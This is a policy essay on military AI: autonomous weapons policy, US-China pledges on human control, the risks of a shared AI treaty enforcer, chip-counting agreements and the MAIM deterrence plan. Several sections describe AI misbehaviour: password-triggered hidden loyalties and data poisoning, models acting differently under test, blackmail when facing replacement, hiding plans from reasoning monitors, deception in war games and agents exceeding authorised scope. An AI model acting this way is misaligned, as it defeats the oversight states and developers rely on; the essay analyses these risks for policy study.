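American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use. The appropriate level of judgment can be very low when time is short. For example, a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, so the crew makes its decision when it switches the gun on.

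Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would apply the term to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under a narrower definition, a drone whose pilot presses the firing button isn't autonomous, even if the software found the target, ranked it first and gave the pilot four seconds to object.

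The American military is spending heavily on such systems. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Its 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. The request for the entire Marine Corps was smaller, at $52.8 billion, according to The Cipher Brief. In June, the department's memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* placed many unmanned systems, and the AI and swarming software that run them, under a single manager.

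The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would go further. It would be the 12th American combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*) and would have some of the powers of a separate military service (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Military leaders do not expect the command to exist until about a year after the September announcement (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). SOUTHCOM, the headquarters for Central and South America and the Caribbean, established a separate regional command of the same name in April (SOUTHCOM, 2026).

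*Autonomous Warfare*, from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, promises competitions to find systems that "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". Sparing soldiers is a good reason to automate, and doing so could also end the human veto unintentionally. The plans still include people, however. Military Times reports that the Pentagon will create new military careers in autonomous warfare, and many of the drones will need crews to prepare, launch and supervise them.

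Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, and to keep soldiers' own skills from fading. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd.

In February 2026, Anthropic tried to keep a veto of its own over military uses of its AI model, Claude. It had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide what the military may do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without people, and lacked the judgment of trained troops. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop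 using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Anthropic's refusal resembled a soldier's in some ways, but a few executives made it for every copy of the model at once. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it on the day of Trump's order. A supplier's veto works only if other suppliers refuse too, or if replacing the system takes a long time. Amodei may also drop his objection as the technology improves, since he did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle. The case is better evidence that the American government wants to set the limits on its machines itself, since it objected to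 Anthropic setting them even though it said those limits would not affect its plans.

Russia and China are automating their forces too. An opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee described a Russian drone command that hunts artillery and supply hubs behind Ukrainian lines. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers expect to use AI at every level of command. Chinese party leaders might also value machines for their obedience. In January 2026, after a series of purges, China's Defence Ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior officer. A leader who distrusts his generals has a reason to replace some of them with software. But he would then have to trust the engineers, and the party has much less experience judging whether a model will obey than judging an officer's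 loyalty.

At the United Nations, China has supported banning some autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its proposals cover lethal weapons that act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed their makers' expectations, so an army could satisfy the ban by giving every weapon an off switch. Governments have held formal expert talks since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but these work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The states that would have to give up the most capable weapons are the least willing to be bound. Russia was one of three states that voted against further consultations in the General Assembly in December 2024, while 166 voted in favor, and the United States voted against a similar resolution the following year. Secretary-General António Guterres said in November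 2026 that such weapons were politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China have twice said that people should stay in control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. The agreement covers one kind of decision, which everyone can recognise and no government has taken since 1945. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it, but neither gives up much by complying, since no leader is likely to want a machine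 to start a nuclear war on its own.

The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less definite. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. The first version would require human involvement even when one drone picks a truck to attack, while the second would let a president approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines.

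China's own record contains neither version. On human control, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes only the general call, which it attributes to Xi alone, and does not mention military decisions. It does report an agreement on a plan of action for the relationship as a whole. Governments often leave things out of such records, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but the only accounts of what Xi accepted are American.

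Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither has published a definition of a major military action. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

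Even a precise and verified promise of human control might not preserve the human veto. A president who personally ordered every attack by an entirely robotic army would satisfy both of Bessent's versions, even though no soldier could refuse. To protect the veto, a promise would have to guarantee that several people with some independence from the ruler could stop an operation. Armed forces have long discouraged that kind of independence in handling nuclear weapons. In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

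### From one country to the world

Suppose the United States and China both fully automated their armies, and each army obeyed one leader. This would remove the human veto within each country, but the two armies would still be rivals. Wars might become more likely, because each leader would have fewer people to persuade before a war and fewer soldiers to lose in it.

Zweibelson's use of "singleton" hides this problem. He applies the word to an AI that takes over central decisions for a single organisation or nation, and warns of a catastrophic war between a side that has one and a side trying to build one. In Bostrom's sense, there would be no singleton until one side had won.

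Forethought suggests that a coup in the leading AI country could give its leaders control of the rest of the world. This depends on that country becoming far stronger than all the others, as the imposition view also requires. The coup would change who ruled and might remove people who would have opposed a conquest, but it would not give the country that advantage in strength.

Automation would also help a conqueror by supplying enough troops. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, found in 1995 that restoring order in a hostile territory could take about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, occupying a world of eight billion people would take 160 million soldiers or police. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. No government could recruit 160 million from its own citizens, and foreign recruits might change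 sides. A government with automated factories might be able to build such a force, if it could first defeat every other country's army.

Leaders with automated armies could also unite by agreement, perhaps through AI systems that bargained for them. They would not have to worry about officers refusing to hand their weapons to a common enforcer, and after a coup they might not have to worry about a parliament either. But a leader who had taken power with a robot army would depend on it for survival, and would probably give it up only in return for a guarantee he trusted more.

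Military software with a hidden loyalty could spread across borders more easily than an army could. If 20 countries bought such software from one American company, the person it secretly obeyed could disable or command all 20 armies at once. Smaller American allies would be the most exposed, since few of them can build these systems themselves. But China and Russia would not knowingly run their forces on American software, so that person would control the armies of a large bloc but not those of its main rivals.

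Finally, AI systems in rival armies might cooperate against the governments that deployed them. This is the only one of these routes that wouldn't require anyone to want a world order. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together without permission, but they all ran on one company's models and could exchange messages. American and Chinese systems trained separately and kept on separate networks would find it much harder to coordinate, at least until the two governments connected them to negotiate.

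## Can rival states trust an AI with weapons?

Suppose the United States and China agree to arm a shared AI system that will stop either of them from invading a neighbour or secretly building superintelligence. Once the system is stronger than both armies, neither government can correct a mistake by force. Before they switch it on, they need to know that it will follow its rules, that it will interpret them as both governments intended, that nobody has given it a secret loyalty, and that nobody can alter it afterwards, but engineers can check only part of this today.

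### Obeying the rules

Inspectors can't predict what an AI model will do by reading its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than instructions written by engineers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to particular concepts, but that is not enough to work out whether an AI enforcer would fire on an invading army.

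Inspectors would therefore have to watch what the AI does, for example by running it through simulated border crises. If it made no mistakes in 10,000 of them, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, a system that made 100 decisions a year about using force would have a 3% chance of making a wrong one in any given year and a 78% chance of making at least one over fifty years. The true rate might be far lower, but 10,000 simulations would not be enough to show it.

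The calculation also holds only if real crises resemble the simulated ones and the system behaves the same way in both. Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which leading AI agents used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often against direct orders.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors could read it. This helps, but the text may not reflect what produced the decision. In some experiments, researchers penalised models for writing out plans to misbehave, and the models learned to leave the plans out. Future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text.

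*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments might accept a system they did not understand if they had tested it until both sides found its conclusions acceptable. People already trust judges whose rulings are consistent, though nobody can read a judge's mind. Such testing might be enough for a trade agreement, but the most important case for an armed enforcer might be one that had never come up before.

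### How present models behave

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they would handle a crisis. In each game, copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day the copies chose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and the nations often built up their arms even when the game began in peace. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training given to the public version. All five models are now several generations old.

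In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a leader announced what it intended to do and then chose what to actually do. It had 30 options, which Payne scored by severity. A full conventional assault scored 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000.

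At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for giving ground. They also deceived each other, for example by announcing restraint and then escalating. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and much more aggressive in some that had one. That is worrying in an AI enforcer, because real crises usually have deadlines.

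The models in these games were playing national leaders in a contest, and an enforcer would have different instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple changes to an earlier war game, both of which ordinary users could make, and escalation fell substantially. This result is more reassuring for a government that wants a cautious military adviser than for rivals sharing an enforcer, because it means that whoever writes the system's instructions controls much of its behaviour.

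AI agents also exceeded their authority outside such games in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. States would mainly want an enforcer to stay within its authorised scope. Nobody had built these systems to enforce a treaty, and OpenAI found the problem before release. But the companies that built them are among the most capable in the world and had strong reasons to prevent this behaviour.

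### Hidden loyalties

An AI enforcer could pass every simulation and still secretly serve one side. For example, American engineers could train it to obey anyone who gave it a certain password of 12 letters and digits. There are about 3 × 10²¹ such passwords, so Chinese inspectors trying a billion a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. They might find the loyalty by studying the model's weights, but no known method can guarantee that a model has no hidden loyalty.

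The two governments could instead train a new system together. They would agree on the data and code, then check that the finished model was made from them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to check, which is to repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. This could expose a secret substitution, but the paper lists detecting code and data designed to fool the check as an unsolved problem.

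Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that engineers had used the agreed data, and one side might have poisoned that data before the other agreed to it. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, such attacks have worked regardless of the size of the training set, and larger models are more susceptible. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and leading chatbots later repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time in tests. If the governments used their national models to teach the new one, it might also pick up those models' preferences from text that looked harmless to people.

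The state with better AI would be better at both hiding a loyalty in a jointly trained system and finding one. Joint training is therefore safest between states with similarly capable AI. A state that was falling behind would most need an enforcer, but it would also be the least able to check that enforcer for hidden loyalties.

Each government could also build its own system, with the weapons set to fire only if both systems agreed. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. An American system with a hidden loyalty could then not attack China by itself. But if the United States invaded a neighbour, the same system could protect the invaders by withholding its agreement, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. If either system could fire alone, one hidden loyalty would be enough to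 start a war. A third system with a casting vote would shift these suspicions to whoever built it.

### Reading the treaty

Suppose a treaty bans armed attacks, and one state's coastguard rams another's fishing boats near a disputed reef. The enforcer has to decide whether this is an armed attack. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpreters must read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, they may consult the records of the negotiations.

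Language models can already do some of this well. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave them average to superior scores, and a few nearly perfect ones, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more serious problem when they asked models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and accept as law. The models described the right method and gave plausible answers, so a government that read only the answers would not have known that the models hadn't used that method. They had instead searched the literature in general, including reports by non-profit groups, which are not evidence of what states do.

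A treaty may have more than one defensible reading. A foreign ministry's lawyers look for one that favours their government, and states would probably want their own treaty-following agents to do the same. In a dispute over the reef, each country's agents could then sincerely conclude that the other side had broken the treaty. A common enforcer would need to look for the best reading, as a neutral judge does, but a state that lost a ruling would have trouble telling whether the reading was impartial or biased.

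How the parties act after signing a treaty affects its meaning, so a state could also fake evidence of that conduct. It might fill the internet with false reports that both sides had tolerated ramming for years. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes limiting agents to authenticated records, which would stop crude forgeries, but the parties would still have to agree on which records to include.

Agents might also find loopholes. One could reason that a treaty does not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor a state official. The parties could prevent this by naming the agents in the text. A plan split among many agents is harder to deal with. One might order fuel, another clear a railway line and a third move tanks, each concluding that its own part is lawful, though together they are preparing an invasion.

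Treaties could become much more detailed, since models can read very long documents. Negotiators could list every reef, base and type of vessel, with a rule for each. But they may lack the time or the will to agree on so much, and a longer text is more likely to contradict itself.

A human tribunal could resolve ambiguities in the text, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea does for its own convention. It could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so the enforcer would not have to wait months for a judgment during an invasion. Such a tribunal is probably the best remedy for ambiguity, but it would bring back the contest over appointments that Waltz predicted.

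The parties would also have to decide who was responsible for mistakes. For agents that serve a single country, *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the country is responsible for what they do. The country gives them instructions, supplies their computing power and can stop them, so international law could treat their actions as its own without making the agents legal persons. This reasoning does not apply to a common enforcer, because no single country could stop it. The founders would have to accept joint responsibility. Otherwise, if the enforcer sank the wrong ship, nobody might compensate the victims.

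*Treaty-Following AI* says today's agents are too brittle and unreliable for even the national version, but expects more capable ones in the near to medium term.

### Tampering

Checking whether anyone has changed a model is easier than checking what the model will do. A standard cryptographic method turns all the weights into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight is altered. The two governments could record the fingerprint when they approved the enforcer, and inspectors could later check the model against it. The governments could also hold the weights in joint custody, each keeping an encryption key and posting guards at the data centre, so that neither could load a new version alone.

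Both governments would still have to trust the machines that ran these checks. Baker and colleagues warn that security features inside AI chips have unsolved technical problems, and that the chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy. China, for example, might have to rely on chips designed by an American company. Engineers also still need to develop sealed enclosures that reveal tampering.

A state could also change what the enforcer did without touching its weights. It might feed the system false satellite images of an empty border, or find real images that confused it. Scher and colleagues note that people can fairly easily write inputs that make current models produce what their developers tried to prevent. A state with its own copy of the enforcer could practise in private until it found a way to make the system mistake tanks for lorries. Giving each side a copy would improve its chances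 of finding hidden loyalties, but also of learning to fool the system. The two governments could reduce that risk, and still check for loyalties, by examining the model together in a sealed facility that neither could take a copy out of.

Rival states could not leave the AI enforcer unchanged forever, because it would eventually face weapons that did not exist when they built it and would need new training to recognise and defeat them. Every update would require the same checks as the original, and a state that had found a weakness in the current version would have a reason to block the next one.

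### Counting chips instead

States could avoid most of these problems by agreeing to limit the specialised chips used to train AI. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of these chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can look for the chips and count them without having to judge how an AI system would behave.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted such an agreement in November 2025. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. Its limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

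| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a banned training run.

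That protection would weaken as training methods improved. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, it would be 27 times lower after three more years, and the same 16 chips could match today's four-year run in under two months. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Its drafters think such bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers.

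The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in almost every other country through influence, benefits and, if necessary, sanctions.

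*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads authority more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. Eight members could vote to send inspectors into a Chinese or American data centre even if both countries objected. MIRI's two-power council looks more acceptable to China and the United States, though less so to other countries.

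It is less clear whether inspectors could catch a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, a cheat would escape all six once in 64 attempts on average. But the checks are not fully independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programmes.

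The verification methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. They also consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, while MIRI's limit of 16 chips would require inspectors to find much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities that may also hold military secrets.

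States could survive being wrong about a chip agreement, which gives it a large advantage over an AI enforcer. If the inspectors missed a secret data centre, the other countries would still have their armies and spies, and could leave the agreement or act against the cheat. MIRI's draft agreement relies on countries keeping this ability to act. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means, so national armies would help to enforce the limits.

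This is a good reason to expect a human-run agreement to come first. The agreement would give researchers time to learn how to check an AI enforcer. It might also make an enforcer less necessary, because if nobody could build superintelligence, no state would need to fear that a rival was about to become unbeatable. Territorial disputes would remain, but the nuclear powers have lived with those for decades.

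The agreement would be most vulnerable to a state that left it openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. A model trained with that much computation would not be superintelligent, since larger models already exist, but the race would resume with all the hardware in place. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaving the hardware intact so that people can keep using today's AI. They also acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and that there is no political will for it yet.

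### How much trust would be enough

If, as supporters of an AI enforcer argue, a deal only has to be better than the alternative, even quite suspicious governments could agree to one. In the earlier example, State B gets 40 from a binding division of the territory and can expect 30 from war. If the enforcer might secretly serve A and leave B with nothing, B should sign as long as it puts the chance of this below 25%. A can expect 60 from the deal and 50 from war, so it should sign if it puts the chance of the opposite betrayal below about 17%.

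States would have to be far more confident if a faulty enforcer could do worse than give away a territory. Suppose B thinks the enforcer might destroy the whole country, and counts that as a loss of 960 on the same scale. B should then sign only if it puts the chance of this below 1%. But if refusing meant a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, through war or a continued race, B should accept a risk of up to about 6% from the enforcer. The argument is strongest for governments that already consider the race very dangerous. It also depends on a believable estimate of the risk, and nobody can yet tell a 1% chance of a hidden flaw from a 6% one.

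A different argument is that keeping the peace requires much less of an AI than governing does. A system that only prevented invasions and stopped anyone from building more capable AI would not need opinions about taxes or religion. It might not need to be superintelligent either, if enough copies of a roughly human-level system could do the work. Most people can think of someone they would trust to enforce a few simple rules, even if a billion copies of that person were enforcing them. They might not trust the same person to design a more intelligent successor, which would then design another, until nobody understood the values of the system that ruled them. States should therefore stop at the weakest AI that can keep the peace, at least for a long time.

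This is right about the enforcer's goal but underestimates the power it would need. The enforcer would have to be too strong for any founder to fight, and it would have to monitor laboratories in every country to find secret weapons projects. An AI capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal would probably also be good at many things nobody had asked it to do, so a mistake about its goal could still be disastrous.

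An AI charged only with enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction might have to supervise much of medical research if small laboratories became able to make extremely dangerous viruses. Even if all the major powers then agreed to change or end its mandate, they would depend on the AI to accept their decision.

MIRI's limits would probably prevent anyone from building even this narrower system, so states that had adopted the limits would first have to agree to raise them. By then, their inspectors might have years of experience in one another's data centres and could supervise the enforcer's training from the beginning. That would make it harder to give the enforcer a hidden loyalty or swap it for another system. The founding states would still have to hand over the weapons before they had seen the enforcer use force against a founding state.

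## Could the other states stop a leading power?

Other states could try to stop a leading power before it built superintelligence, by slowing its project or catching up. If that failed, they could try to make conquest too dangerous to attempt. The main protection then would be nuclear weapons, which only nine states have.

### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear deterrent works if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. A state with such weapons does not have to match its enemy's army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet no country can invade it without risking a nuclear attack. Even a bloc that had grown to produce 98% of the world's output could not safely occupy a small nuclear state.

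The leader could escape this danger only by destroying its rival's weapons before anyone launched them, or by intercepting almost all of them afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make either possible. It might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that worked. The leader would then have what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", and its rivals would be at its mercy.

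James Fearon, whose theory of failed bargaining underlies the case for an AI enforcer, thinks this is very unlikely, mainly because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND helped to commission.

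Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three would survive. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would be a 26% chance that at least one survived. These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others, but a single hidden flaw in the plan could spare dozens at once. The attacker would also have no way to check whether its chance was 99.9% or 99%.

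Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because the ocean is large and noisy, and a faint signal at one sensor could be almost anything. An AI system might find a submarine by comparing signals from many sensors, but the attacker would have to place those sensors across the oceans and keep weapons close enough to hit every submarine at the same time. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much incomplete data may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys can make it harder. A state that feared for its submarines could also move some of them to a large lake. Fearon cites a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China.

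Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with decoys, and nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia, partly in response to American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances underwater. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leading power's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. The leading power might instead try to hack a rival's command network to disable it, but governments already keep much of these networks off the internet and could isolate them further. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry by then.

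Fearon's argument is convincing for the first years after a breakthrough, because the defender already has its weapons, while the attacker has to design, build and install new sensors and interceptors around the world. It is less convincing for a leading power with ten years of automated industry, because the defender's countermeasures also take time to build. Fearon acknowledges that AI could weaken existing deterrents, and expects that states would respond with a costly and dangerous arms race.

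Nuclear weapons are also better at preventing invasion than at preventing a gradual loss of power. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage. A government facing overthrow can credibly threaten nuclear war. The threat would be much less credible as a response to a rival that had claimed most of the resources in space or quietly hacked the government's AI laboratories. A leading power that took such steps one at a time might never give its rivals a good moment to retaliate.

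### How much a lead is worth

How long other states have to act depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast it is moving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. This is close to MIRI's figure of about six months. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. This gap is probably shorter than the Chinese one partly because some strong open models were American.

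The gap between open and closed models matters most to countries that don't train advanced AI themselves. As long as companies keep publishing strong models, any country with enough chips can run one that is only months old. But these estimates cover only released models, and a company's best internal models can be ahead of anything outsiders can measure.

Some writers find such short leads reassuring. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Whether a lead of a few months is reassuring depends on how fast AI is improving.

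A six-month lead in AI would be a real advantage, but hardly enough to let a country disarm its enemies. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When the leader's AI can complete 28-hour tasks, its rival's can complete 10-hour ones.

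Now suppose the leader automates its AI research and makes ten years of progress in one. Its rival does the same six months later. By then, the leader has added progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

| Speed of the leader's progress | Ordinary progress in six months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Three times as fast | 18 months | 23 times |
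| Ten times as fast | 5 years | about 33,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, since task length may stop being a useful measure long before then. But it shows how a lead that is harmless today could become decisive even if it stays the same length. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives essentially this answer to Wildeford and Delaney.

The speed-up is uncertain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which would equal a million human researchers. They assume for illustration that this would make progress only ten times faster overall. If experiments or a shortage of chips limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the ordinary pace, and rivals would have much longer to respond.

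### Stealing models and withholding chips

A rival that cannot build the leader's AI might steal it. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. Hendrycks and colleagues think American companies would need years of intense effort to keep a superpower out. A single undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of these companies. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive away many people the companies depend on.

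The thief would also need chips. If China stole a model but had a fifth as many suitable chips, it could run only about a fifth as many copies, and its automated research would be slower. It would have to keep stealing newer models, because if progress were ten times as fast as now, a month-old copy would be as outdated as a ten-month-old copy is today. A company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its model's weights. The thief would then hesitate to use the model in its armed forces, whether or not the announcement was true.

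Stealing AI models would not stop a leader, but it could keep a rival close enough to avoid defeat. It might even reduce the danger of war, since a government that expects to steal the next model has less reason to bomb the data centre training it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use.

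Restricting the leader's supply of chips would take longer to work. A few firms make the most advanced chips, so a country such as the Netherlands could refuse to sell machines or parts until the leader shared its models. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block this supply chain for months or years. But the chips already in the leader's data centres would keep working. An embargo that began a year before an intelligence explosion might make it much smaller, while one that began during the explosion might have no effect until it was over. So the countries with the most leverage would have to use it early, while the danger was still uncertain and they were still earning money from the sales.

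Most of these countries are American allies, so the threat works much better against China than against the United States. China could attack Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. An attack would stop the United States from getting many new chips but leave it with the ones it already has, and could start the war China was hoping to avoid.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

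The best-known plan for stopping a leading power is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The plan's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

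The argument starts from the position of a country that is losing the race to build superintelligence. If the leader built one and controlled it, the losing country would be at the leader's mercy. If the leader lost control, both countries could be destroyed. The losing country therefore has reason to prevent either outcome, and no promise from the leader would reassure it.

A rival state could respond in increasingly severe ways, starting by spying on the leader's AI project. It could then secretly sabotage the training, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the data or by hacking the software so that chips failed more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the leader might not realise it had been attacked. If sabotage failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling system or power supply. It could then fire missiles at the data centre, though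 Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

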